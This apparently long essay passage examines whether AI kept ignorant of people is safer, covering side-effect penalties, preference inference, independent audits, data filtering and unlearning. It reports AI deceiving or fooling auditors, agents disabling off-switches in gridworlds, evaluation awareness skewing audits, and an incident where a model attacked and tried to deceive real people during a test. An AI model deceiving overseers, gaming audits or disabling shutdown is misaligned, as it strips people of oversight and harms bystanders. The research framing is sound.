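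Even the best baseline can fail when doing nothing is harmful. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an AI driving on a winding road. The car would crash if the AI did nothing, so the AI receives no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. Similarly, an AI that already ran the town's pumps could cut off the water with little penalty, because the taps would run dry anyway if it did nothing.

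The success in these gridworlds also depended partly on human judgement. The formula for relative reachability contains no human values, but the researchers tried eight values of β for each penalty and kept the one that scored best on a measure reflecting what the designers really wanted.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation, the other well-known measure, is based on goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the AI a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. The AI doesn't pursue these goals, but it loses reward for any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

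R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the AI could achieve on auxiliary goal i after that action, ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Turner and colleagues reason that an AI that stays able to achieve many arbitrary goals will usually stay able to achieve the one its designers should have given it. Breaking a vase, for instance, hinders every goal that involves the vase.

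Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, one to keep the town's reservoir full and one to keep the other full, each worth 1. Draining either reservoir ruins one of the two goals and incurs a penalty of λ/2, so the AI is indifferent again. A random set of goals might include more that depend on the town's reservoir, but it is just as likely to include more that depend on the other.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds with 30 random auxiliary goals. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task and lost 2 for that gridworld's side effect, such as bumping into a person or disabling its off-switch, a penalty hidden from the agent. A version that planned ahead with a perfect model of the gridworld completed every task it should have and avoided all five side effects. A version that learned without such a model disabled the switch. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached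 its goal, because finishing a task also ended its chances of pursuing anything else.

The strongest case for these measures, suggested by the off-switch test, is that the formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An AI that took over the region's water network would become much better at pursuing almost any goal, so it would receive a heavy penalty. An AI that kills everyone has probably gained a great deal of power first, and the penalty applies to that gain whether or not the AI knows what people need. So a measure that can't protect the town's water might still help prevent extinction, which matters more to the fifth premise.

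But the penalty can only deter the AI if it foresees the gain. In a gridworld, an AI with a perfect model can predict that the switch will end the episode. In a real factory, people decide whether to switch an AI off, and an AI without a model of humans can't predict what they will do. It may not realise that moving its pumps to a locked building makes it harder to stop, so the measure is less reliable for such an AI.

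### SafeLife and later attempts

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. Nearby green patterns are often fragile, and destroying them neither earns nor loses the agent points. A separate score, not used in training, measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

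Wainwright and Eckersley also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. The table gives average results for building patterns in levels that would otherwise stay still and in levels where new cells keep appearing at random. Task score and damage are percentages of the possible maximum.

| Penalty per changed cell | Task score, still levels | Damage, still levels | Task score, random growth | Damage, random growth |
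|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 35% | 48% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 33% | 39% | 22% |
| 1.0 | 42% | 21% | 29% | 23% |
| 1.5 | 26% | 13% | 3% | 7% |
| 2.0 | 27% | 13% | not reported | not reported |

In the still levels, a moderate penalty worked reasonably well, preventing two-fifths of the damage with little loss of performance. In levels with random growth, the agents kept doing a lot of damage until they had almost stopped doing their task. In another test, agents only had to find the exit, and without a penalty they did so in 64% of levels. Even a penalty of 0.1 cut this to 6.7% and didn't reduce the damage at all.

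*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, with better results. It used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from what the agent saw while moving at random. In levels with random growth, the agent earned 11% more reward than one trained without a penalty and did 39% as much damage. But in a task that involved removing red cells, it did about three-quarters as much damage as the agent without a penalty. Raising λ, the weight of the penalty, made the agent more cautious until it eventually stopped moving.

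This was progress, since the auxiliary goal contained no information about which patterns the designers wanted to protect. But SafeLife's green patterns suit this kind of penalty because they are delicate, and destroying one rules out many possibilities. The town's reservoir is no more delicate than the other reservoir. If SafeLife had two identical patterns and the designers cared about only one, the penalty would give the agent no reason to spare that one in particular.

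A recent version of the method makes λ easier to set. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lets designers use any scoring function in place of the calculations about auxiliary goals. It also adjusts λ while the agent works, which guarantees a limit on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. Someone still has to decide which outcomes are undesirable, and making that decision for a town's water supply requires knowledge of people.

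Developers also put simple warning labels on the tools that language-model agents use. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to software tools, lets developers mark a tool as "read-only" or "destructive". *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites a survey of 98,291 tools that found these labels are common but too coarse to show what a particular action will do. The valves on both reservoirs, for example, would presumably be labelled "destructive". In the paper's attempt to train small models to pay attention to the labels, none learned to ask which contact a user meant when the request was ambiguous.

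### The bits that an impact measure lacks

One commenter on *Thoughts on Human Models* described the difficulty in terms of bits. An AI could behave in an enormous number of ways, and each bit of information about what people want halves the number that remain. A preference for small changes supplies only a few bits. The cooling AI needs one more to determine which reservoir to use, and a project with twenty such choices needs twenty more.

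A stronger penalty on side effects doesn't give the AI the missing information about what people need. The commenter worried that an impact measure strict enough to prevent every catastrophe would produce an AI that never did anything, and the SafeLife agents with the largest penalties did almost nothing. A weaker penalty lets the AI work but also lets it do harm. The size of a change can also be a misleading measure of harm. Emptying a disused quarry moves far more water than emptying the tank on a hospital roof, so a penalty weak enough to allow the first will probably allow the second.

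An engineer could supply the missing information by telling the AI to leave the town's reservoir alone. A few such rules, like a list of approved effects, would reveal very little about people. But a complicated project might need thousands, and the AI could notice that the forbidden reservoirs are always the ones with pipes leading to houses. The commenter concluded that the most useful AI systems will be the ones that take in the most information about what people want, and that a system with that much information understands people very well. Keeping human models out would therefore limit how useful an AI could be. The commenter thought tools that work from formal specifications might be an exception, but expected their usefulness to be limited too.

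This argument damages Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal more than Yudkowsky's. To spare the town, an AI has to know that people need water, but not what they would find worse than death, which is what Yudkowsky would withhold. An AI built on his plan could have thousands of bits about water, roads and noise. The two kinds of knowledge aren't fully separate, because an AI that knows people need water also knows something about how to make them suffer.

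### Learning what people want from the state of the world

A visitor to the two reservoirs could probably guess which one mattered, because the town's has a fence, a pumping station and a treatment plant, while the other is full of weeds. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues turned this kind of guess into an algorithm in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). People have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so the surroundings contain information about what they want. If a vase stands unbroken in a room that someone has been walking through, that person has probably taken care to avoid it.

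The algorithm considers different descriptions, θ, of what a person called Alice might want. For each one, it simulates how Alice would have behaved in the past and calculates how likely that behaviour was to produce the state s₀ that the robot now observes:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ), summed over all histories that end in s₀

It then looks for the θ that makes s₀ most likely and adds that θ to the goal in the robot's instructions. The simulation assumes that Alice usually does what serves her wishes but sometimes makes mistakes, especially when little is at stake.

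Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small simulated environments. It can recommend changes that people want, whereas an impact measure penalises them along with all other changes. In one test, Alice's toy train ran on batteries and the robot had instructions only to go to a purple door. Robots with impact penalties treated picking up a battery as a side effect and let the train run down. The robot with the new algorithm inferred from a missing battery and a running train that Alice wanted the train to keep going, so it put in a fresh battery. In another test, the robot had no instructions, but it saw apples in a basket and went to pick more. The robot with the new algorithm also left a moving train alone, although Krakovna and colleagues had expected a method based on the present state to interfere with changes already under way. A robot with a simpler penalty broke the train to keep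 it in the same place.

The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The robot could infer nothing about her wishes from the fact that the vase was unbroken, and walked into it. A reservoir that the town keeps for droughts and hasn't touched in thirty years might look just as unimportant. The robot also had an exact description of how its environment worked and a list of things that might matter, such as the number of broken vases. Nobody could supply either for a real town.

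Even when the method works, it is a problem for someone trying to build a human-ignorant AI, because it needs a model of how Alice makes choices and produces an estimate of what she wants, both of which are human models. If an error reversed the sign of that estimate, the robot would go out of its way to break vases. In a real town, the same reasoning would reveal where the water comes from and much more, including what people fear, which can be inferred from locks, painkillers and hospitals. A very capable AI that simulated the town's past in enough detail might also commit mind crime. Any AI that can observe the town has access to this information, whether or not its designers want it to draw conclusions.

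### Keeping the AI away from the reservoirs

Those who favour human-ignorant AI can accept most of this and limit what the AI does. An AI that only proves theorems does not control any reservoirs. The engineer could ask a similarly limited AI how much heat a given flow of water will remove, then choose the reservoir without its help, using the one bit of information about the town that the AI lacks.

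This avoids the side effects of the AI's own actions, but it leaves people with more work. *Thoughts on Human Models* acknowledges that people, or other systems that don't model people, would have to restate each useful task without referring to human wishes. Such statements usually leave out something that people care about. If the engineer asks for the cheapest possible cooling system and builds it without checking where the pipes go, the town will lose its water even though the AI only supplied the design. How much an AI could achieve under such restrictions, such as training only on science, is a separate question.

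Alternatively, the AI could propose plans for people to review. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer some support for this. In an extension of their model, a person inspects the state of the world at regular intervals and can give the robot a new objective or switch it off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot might do enormous damage before the first inspection, so the person's safest choice is to switch it off immediately. Inspections are more useful if the robot never sacrifices anything except to gain something included in its objective. The person can then give it an objective that covers whatever currently matters most, let it make small improvements, and change the objective as priorities shift. If the robot also leaves everything else untouched between inspections, and the person picks the right attributes to include in the objective each time, they eventually reach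 the best state that the available resources allow.

These results hold only if the robot works slowly enough for people to react and stays out of their way. They also assume that the person sees every change and knows how much it matters. That is realistic with two reservoirs and a local engineer. But a plan to rebuild a whole country's water supply might run to thousands of pages, and its reviewers would depend on a summary. A human-ignorant AI would be bad at writing one, because it couldn't tell which effects the reviewers would want to know about. The valve that cuts off the town might appear only as a number in a long list of pump settings, and the reviewers might not look for it. Chen and colleagues warn that when an agent appears to have completed a task, people may be reassured and miss the damage. The AI wouldn't be hiding the valve on purpose, since it wouldn't know that the reviewers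 cared about it.

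## Deception, audits and oversight without human models

An AI that understood the people reviewing its water plan would know to mention on the first page of its summary that one valve cuts off the town's water. It would also know how to leave the valve out and still satisfy them. Ignorance of people therefore makes accidents more likely, but it may prevent other disasters by making an AI's work easier to check.

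### Independent audits

Kumar and Garrabrant make this argument with the example of an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers are fairly confident, but not certain, that it is safe. They run it in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, using data about an invented city and then about stranger cities to see whether it still works. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and statistics. The developers must then decide whether to run the AI on the real city and build what it proposes.

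Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the designs more if the AI had no human models. An AI that has learned what people approve of will produce designs suited partly to good transit and partly to getting approval. Where the two differ, the designs will probably favor approval, because the developers can only judge a design by whether it looks good to them. An AI that had correctly learned that people don't want to be fooled would respect that wish. Otherwise, the developers should expect to be fooled whenever a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to teaching to the test. If a student has studied only past papers, their exam result mainly shows how well they take exams rather than how well they know the subject.

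An example with invented numbers illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose the auditors approve 90% of sound designs. They also approve 20% of flawed designs from an AI that knows nothing about humans, but 80% of flawed designs from an AI that knows what auditors like. The first AI's flaws occur without regard to what auditors would notice. The table shows the results for 100 designs from each AI.

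| AI | Sound designs | Sound and approved | Flawed but approved | Chance that an approved design is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-ignorant | 50 | 45 | 10 | 82% |
| With human models, equally good at transit | 50 | 45 | 40 | 53% |
| With human models, better at transit | 90 | 81 | 8 | 91% |

Approval multiplies the odds that a design is sound by 4.5 if the AI doesn't know how to please the auditors, and by only 1.125 if it does. But an AI that knows what passengers need may also design better systems. If more than 80 of its 100 designs are sound, its approved designs are more trustworthy than those of the ignorant AI, even though the developers learn almost nothing from the audit. A forum post about tests for alignment, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, makes the same general point that a better test can't make up for a large enough fall in the quality of what it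 tests.

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who also worked on inferring people's wishes from the state of the world, raised a similar objection. He agreed that making audits less independent increases the risk, but thought choosing a good alignment method mattered far more. He also pointed out that an AI whose work passes an audit must have some information about what people want, since the audit checks whether the work matches it.

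### What repeated debugging does to an audit

Even an AI that knows nothing about its auditors can end up fooling them. When auditors find a flaw, the developers will probably repair the AI and try again. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that over many rounds this favours versions whose flaws the auditors don't notice. They consider this effect weaker than when the AI itself aims at approval, because the developers repair the AI only occasionally, while an AI with human models can aim at approval in everything it does.

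How much weaker depends on what the developers do after a rejection. In an example from *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, one in ten training methods produces an aligned AI. The developers have a test that 90% of aligned AIs pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail, but a misaligned AI needs to change only slightly to pass. If the developers train the AI to pass, it will probably learn to do so whether or not it is aligned, so the chance that it is aligned stays at about 10%. If they instead use the test only after training, discard any AI that fails and start again with another method picked at random, no AI is trained to pass the test, and one that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

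Debugging falls between these extremes, because the developers use what they learned from the failure. The auditors caught flaws in 40 of the ignorant AI's 100 transit designs in the table. Suppose debugging either repairs each of these flaws or replaces it with one that the auditors miss. Approved designs will then be as trustworthy as before only if debugging truly repairs at least five out of six flaws. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* also notes that methods invented by the same community probably share weaknesses, so each failure should lower developers' confidence in the next attempt.

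Developers of language models do much of what worries Kumar and Garrabrant. They use feedback to push a model towards answers that seem more helpful. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that this can teach the model to optimise for the wrong things. The audits are not independent either. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic looked inside its model Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and, in 43% of them, found signs that the model took the situation for a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. Anthropic said little about how the model's behaviour changed, so the audits might make it look better or worse than it is.

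A human-ignorant AI might notice that data about an invented city looks artificial, but it would not know that anyone was judging it or what they hoped to see.

### Why modelling people is close to manipulating them

Kumar and Garrabrant would extend the argument from designs to anything else an AI might do that people would object to, such as hiding its intentions or manipulating its overseers. Both are much easier for an AI with a good psychological model of its overseers. An AI that predicts how reviewers will react to a plan can use the predictions to find and fix the parts that worry them. With a small change, it could use the same predictions to find the description of the plan that worries them least. *Thoughts on Human Models* therefore describes modelling people as very close to manipulating them in the space of possible designs.

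Garrabrant explained this closeness further in a 2021 conversation with Shah. Garrabrant thought a system that models people could easily turn into one that manipulates them, but was more concerned that overseers wouldn't be able to tell the two apart. Garrabrant thought people might learn, with twenty years of hard work, to distinguish an AI thinking about physics from one thinking about humans, but saw no hope of distinguishing an AI trying to manipulate its overseers from one modelling them for a legitimate purpose.

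If Garrabrant is right, forbidding all reasoning about people makes overseers' job easier, because they don't have to decide whether a particular thought about a person is harmless. The rule also forbids a lot of harmless reasoning, but Garrabrant would accept that as long as the AI could still do something useful enough. It is less clear whether to forbid reasoning about agents in general. Garrabrant considered it dangerous too, though less so, and suspected that a very capable AI might be unable to do without it.

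Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to detect in an AI that models people, but was much more optimistic about detecting it. Overseers could test the AI in situations meant to bring out bad behaviour, look inside it for signs of deception, and examine what it would have done in other circumstances. Shah also thought that how much an AI models people depends far more on its task than on the source of its training feedback. On this view, developers can reduce the danger by using AI for physics and engineering rather than for sales and marketing, without trying to keep it strictly ignorant of people.

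Giving an AI a technical task does not stop it from trying to deceive people if it knows about them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which an Anthropic model, during a cybersecurity test, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, the model tried to deceive them, although its instructions didn't call for deception. The model had learned about people in training and used that knowledge when it seemed helpful. An AI without that knowledge might still have attacked the software, but could hardly have tried to persuade anyone.

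The same incident gives some support to both views about detection. The model's written reasoning was so openly deceptive that it apparently led another AI to refuse to summarise it, and an overseer reading it at the time would have had good reason to step in. But when Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the situation, the model often argued on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated, which could make such reasoning harder to monitor. The model's knowledge of people had made the deception possible but had not made the model careful, since in the recreated situation it frequently attacked in cases where, if asked directly, it acknowledged that real people would be harmed.

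### Feedback on reasoning

People can train an AI by judging its results or by judging how it reached them. If the AI designs a bridge, a computer can check whether the bridge holds in a simulation, and the AI learns little about anyone from that check. Judging the reasoning means approving of sensible steps and objecting to reckless ones. Every known way of doing this reflects the habits and opinions of the people who do it, so an AI that learns from many such judgements also learns about its overseers.

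Shah hadn't appreciated this before the conversation, and it made him somewhat more interested in Garrabrant's approach. He supposed, using a number he admitted was made up, that feedback on reasoning might give a physics AI ten times as much information about people as it would otherwise have. For a marketing AI, which has to learn about people anyway, the increase might be 1%. Feedback on reasoning therefore undermines an AI's ignorance of people most in technical subjects, where that ignorance is easiest to achieve.

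A developer who insists on strict ignorance has to train the AI on results alone. The AI then has to discover how to reason through a long search, which Garrabrant compared to evolution, and may end up reasoning in a way nobody understands. A transit AI might use a method that works in every test city but fails in a city with a river. A developer who saw only the successful designs would miss this mistake, though they might have spotted it if they had been correcting the AI's reasoning.

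Under strict ignorance, people can still inspect the finished AI, and Garrabrant's plan depends on their checking that it isn't thinking about humans. If they only decide whether to keep the AI, they reveal very little about themselves. Choosing one of eight trained systems conveys at most three bits, whereas comments on a million steps of reasoning could convey a great deal. But inspectors who find a problem have to discard the AI instead of correcting it. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* imagines training runs that cost $10 billion each, and at that price most developers would be tempted to correct a flawed AI.

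A human-ignorant AI would also be harder to inspect than current models. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) interviewed 25 experts for a report on oversight. The report's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, describes the reasoning that models write in readable text as one of the strongest sources of oversight available. An AI that had never learned a human language would produce no such text. A theorem-proving system produces steps that a program can check, but those steps don't reveal why the system chose them.

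Shah's preferred route also has problems. UK AISI identified more than twenty ways in which current oversight could get worse. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

Garrabrant leaned towards thinking human feedback is riskier, but wasn't confident, and mainly wanted researchers to work on both approaches because their risks are so different. Shah mostly accepted that an AI somewhat more capable than people would be safer if it were ignorant of them, because it would have to understand people to turn on them successfully. Shah was far more afraid of an AI that was ignorant of people but vastly more capable than them. If it had goals of its own, it might seek more resources, study the world to get them, and learn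 about people very quickly. An AI trained with human feedback might at least have learned to try to help. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should keep human values out of AI forever.

### Distress and vague corrections

Overseers also need to correct an AI while it works. Suppose the transit AI runs the trains as well as planning the routes, and a door closes on a passenger's arm. People on the platform scream. An AI that understood people would hold the train before anyone explained what was wrong, but to a human-ignorant AI the screams are only a higher microphone reading. Its designers can give it an emergency stop that works without any human model, but someone has to reach the button in time. They could also program it to stop for screams, but they would have to anticipate the need for that rule.

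Vague corrections cause a similar problem. An engineer who tells the AI to take the curves more slowly probably doesn't want standing passengers to fall. An AI that can work this out will also brake more gently at stations, but a human-ignorant AI will only slow down in the curves, and passengers will keep falling when it brakes at stations.

The engineer may also be mistaken about what the AI is doing. If the engineer approves a night-time schedule while wrongly believing that the trains run underground, the AI shouldn't conclude that nobody minds the noise. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes that an AI should model what its evaluators believe to interpret their feedback more reliably. The feedback sometimes remains ambiguous even then, but an AI without human models can't use this method at all.

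Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a compromise, an AI that may model minds only in ways its designers have approved. It might model some of its programmers' intentions well enough to interpret their instructions but too crudely to manipulate them. This would take a lot of supervision, and people couldn't keep up if they had to approve every new subject involving humans and the AI came up with one each second. Kumar and Garrabrant seem less drawn to compromise. They write that developers should model people either very well or not at all, depending on whether modelling them is a good idea.

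A commenter on the Arbital page objected to the whole approach, finding it hard to imagine an AI that people could more or less control until it started thinking about them. The commenter argued that such a flaw would indicate something deeply wrong with the AI, which would probably cause trouble in some other way. This is a good reason not to rely only on keeping the AI ignorant of humans, but even a deeply flawed AI would do less harm if it couldn't deceive the people trying to stop it.

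### When ignorance lowers the risk

An AI's ignorance of humans helps most against catastrophes that require it to fool people. An AI that wanted to turn the planet into steel would have to keep people from switching it off, and until it was very powerful, it would probably have to hide its intentions from them. An AI that didn't understand people would be bad at this. The advantage disappears if the AI can win by force or learn about people before anyone notices.

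An AI can drain a town's reservoir by mistake without deceiving anyone. Ignorance of humans makes such accidents more likely, and its benefits can outweigh this only if people check the AI's plans before anything irreversible happens. With the numbers in the table, approval is four times as informative when the AI is ignorant. An approved design is therefore more likely to be sound if it comes from an ignorant AI, as long as ignorance reduces the odds of a sound design before review by less than a factor of four. That seems plausible for a bridge, whose safety depends mostly on loads and materials. It is less plausible for a transit system, because so much of the design depends on what passengers need.

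If the AI operates the trains or the valves itself, it may do the damage before anyone has checked. Even a careful audit can miss harm that takes decades to appear, such as slow groundwater contamination from a tunnel. Someone who could follow the AI's reasoning might notice that it left out the groundwater, but strict ignorance makes that reasoning harder to follow and prevents people from training the AI to reason better.

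## Whether a capable AI can be kept ignorant of people

The case for human-ignorant AI depends on the system continuing to lack information about people. An AI that can't fool its auditors this year may be able to next year if it has learned about people by then. Developers would have to keep that information out during training, and then stop the AI from picking it up once it is in use.

### An AI that studies only science

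*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a design called STEM AI, in which developers would train the AI only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which examine what goes on inside a model, to make sure it never thinks about anything outside its sandbox. An AI designing a battery could think about lithium and voltage, but not about the people who would buy the battery or the engineers who would test it.

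Hubinger doesn't expect the training alone to make a STEM AI safe. The AI that did best on sufficiently hard scientific problems would probably have goals that brought it into conflict with people, for instance because it sought more computers. The hope is that the transparency tools would keep training from producing such an AI, and that the AI would be easier to check without human models. But an AI that thinks only about science might build a second AI to help with its work, and the second might think about things outside the sandbox. Hubinger suggests either preventing the AI from searching for ways to reach a goal, or limiting any such search to the immediate task. He is unsure which is right for a STEM AI.

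A safe design is of little use if it is too expensive to build or nobody wants what it produces. Whether a STEM AI would be too expensive depends on how hard science is for machine learning compared with language, which was an open question in 2020. Hubinger worries more about how useful it would be. It couldn't run a company or teach a class, although a cure for a major illness might be worth more than either. Unlike all the other proposals in the overview, it also couldn't help align later AI systems with people, because that work involves thinking about people. A STEM AI might therefore invent the hardware for a much more dangerous AI without making that AI any safer. Using it to develop a technology such as whole-brain emulation, which copies a human brain into a computer, might help, but Hubinger isn't sure.

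### Garrabrant's three claims

In the 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant made three claims: developers may be able to build an AI that does science without modelling people, such an AI may be safer, and it may be enough to save the world. Garrabrant gave the second claim a moderate probability and the third a small one, but thought the combination likely enough to deserve a lot of attention. For illustration, if the claims were independent and had probabilities of 50%, 50% and 10%, the chance that all three are true would be one in forty.

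"Saving the world" here means using the AI to get through the period in which somebody could build a catastrophic AI. As a concrete but admittedly silly example, Garrabrant suggested having the AI turn Jupiter into a supercomputer and invent a brain scanner. People could then run an enormous organisation of simulated humans who consult one another on hard questions. People, rather than an AI, would then work on the safety problem, and they would have far more time to think about it.

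Shah was somewhat more pessimistic about each claim. He accepted that an AI can do some science without knowing about people, as AlphaFold does when it predicts the shapes of proteins. But he would have bet against an AI learning to reason well about science in general without human help, because it is much easier to learn reasoning from people. Overall, he thought that a plan using human feedback was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

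Much of that difference comes from competition. In comments on *Thoughts on Human Models*, Shah had argued that AI with human models will be more useful, so developers who avoid them will lose out to those who don't. Research on avoiding human models would then matter mainly if one developer got far ahead and used its AI to stop the rest, or if the whole world agreed not to build the dangerous kind. Even with a lead, a developer whose AI lacked human models couldn't have it plan a campaign to influence governments, because it couldn't predict how they would react. People would have to make the plan, and the AI would supply a piece of technology. One listener to the 2021 conversation thought that somebody who had invented nuclear weapons in 1800 could have used them to steer the world. Shah doubted it, unless the inventor was already a great power. Another listener pointed out that a developer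 who took control would still have to work out how to make AI safe.

In a separate forum discussion, a commenter raised the same worry, complaining that nobody had a plausible plan for using a STEM AI to deal with someone else's unrestricted AI a year later. One answer was that a good sandbox might reduce performance so little that even selfish developers would use it. That may be true for a developer who wants proofs but, as another participant noted, not for one who wants to improve medicine.

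### What current models know about people

Developers have mostly built general models instead. The leading models of December 2026 learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and they do mathematics and science as well as conversation. A model may therefore have learned a great deal about psychology even if the proof it writes contains none. The systems closest to a STEM AI are narrow. AlphaFold learned from the sequences and structures of proteins, and a program can become very good at Go by playing against itself, but neither can take up a new science.

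Language models have contained a good deal of knowledge about people for some time. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes a replication effort in which GPT-4, now an old model, reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in dozens of published psychology experiments. It reproduced 46% to 63% of the effects in which one factor's influence depended on another. The model can't simply have memorised such results, because it also predicted the direction and relative strength of effects in unpublished experiments, often more reliably than human experts, according to a study cited in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025).

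More recent results are mixed. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) gave models some of a person's questionnaire answers or writings and asked them to predict that person's other answers. Leading general models averaged 39% to 42% accuracy across 29 subjects, compared with 50% for a model the researchers had trained on psychological data. The general models also exaggerated the effects of experiments. On average they missed the true size by at least 1.25 standard deviations, which is more than psychologists usually require to call an effect large.

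Predicting what someone believes is a different skill. In a story where Ben moves a cake while Amy is out of the room, a model has to predict that Amy still thinks the cake is in its old place. In an experiment published in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 was almost perfect at a task of this kind. Human adults do less well because their own knowledge of where the object is biases their guesses about what others believe. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used much harder questions, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. GPT-6 Sol got 92% of the simplest questions right, but only 32.5% of those with four layers of belief. People in a small pilot, who couldn't reread the stories, got about 7% of the four-layer questions right.

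Models can also plan actions that would lead someone to believe a particular thing. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested this ability. GPT-5 did better than people and Claude Sonnet 4.5 roughly matched them, and both models now have successors.

The knowledge that matters most for targeted suffering is basic enough for a child to have, such as that burns hurt and that people dread losing their families. None of these tests measures it. Predicting how a stranger will fill in a questionnaire is harder, so a model could do badly on every test above and still have enough basic knowledge of people to cause targeted suffering.

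### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to keep a language model ignorant of something is to remove it from the model's training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). Their simplest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a technical list, about 8% of the documents. The models trained on filtered text did poorly on questions about the removed biology and about as well as an unfiltered model on everything else.

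The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the forbidden subject. (A token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of a word.) The models were still resistant to relearning it, whereas people can usually undo safeguards that developers add after training within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens isn't a large amount in absolute terms, but they think that collecting good text on a dangerous subject could cost an attacker a lot of money. An attacker could get text about people for free from a public library.

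Filtering didn't stop the models from using the missing facts when someone supplied them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the relevant summary was in the prompt. Further training that scrambles a model's processing of the forbidden subject largely prevented this, but no combination of defences held up when someone both retrained the model and put a summary in the prompt. A person could likewise describe human fears to a model that had never read about them, provided the model could understand the description. The filtered models knew English and ordinary biology and lacked only a narrow set of facts, whereas a system that had learned only formal proofs couldn't use a page about grief because it couldn't read it.

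Later studies have made filtering more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Stray phrases can matter, since GPT-2 learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French sentence. They filtered out medical content as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent was about a thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

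A model may quickly relearn what was filtered from its training data. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents from the training data of a model with about a billion parameters, then retrained it on medical research papers. It caught up with an unfiltered model on such papers after only 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. When they also added a step after every 50 ordinary training steps to make the filtered model worse at predicting medical documents, it needed 2.1 million tokens to catch up, about twenty times as many. The method somewhat harmed the model's knowledge of biology, though much less than its knowledge of medicine.

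### Removing knowledge that is already there

Developers can also try to remove knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning. One common method disrupts a model's internal activity on text about the unwanted subject while leaving its activity on other text unchanged. A little retraining usually restores the knowledge, perhaps because the method hides more of it than it removes.

A third approach is to train the network so that the unwanted knowledge collects in a part that developers can delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did this with a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of every layer for biology. Training on biology articles changed only the reserved part. During training on certain other articles, the researchers switched that part off so that the rest of the network learned to work without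 it. After training, they deleted it. Training this way took about 6% more computing power to reach the same general knowledge.

This approach's main advantage is that it tolerates filtering mistakes. If a filter misses an article about biology, the whole model learns from it. In Shilov and colleagues' experiments, unlabelled text on the forbidden subject mostly changed the reserved part anyway, because that part had already begun to specialise. Filters for large collections of text make many mistakes. One setting of the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

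*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to models made up of many "experts", subnetworks that each handle some of the text. The method moves hazardous knowledge into a few experts that a developer can remove, and trains the others to work without them. A developer could in principle keep two versions of a model, one that understood people and one that didn't. But anyone who obtained the removed experts might be able to put them back.

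The table shows how much retraining it took to restore the removed knowledge in three of these studies.

| Knowledge removed | Parameters | Method | Tokens of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology related to weapons | 6.9 billion | Filtering documents | Still resistant after 300 million |
| Biology | 254 million | Unlearning after training | 13 million |
| Biology | 254 million | Filtering documents | 85–92 million |
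| Biology | 254 million | Deleting a reserved part | 92 million |
| Medicine | 1 billion | Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
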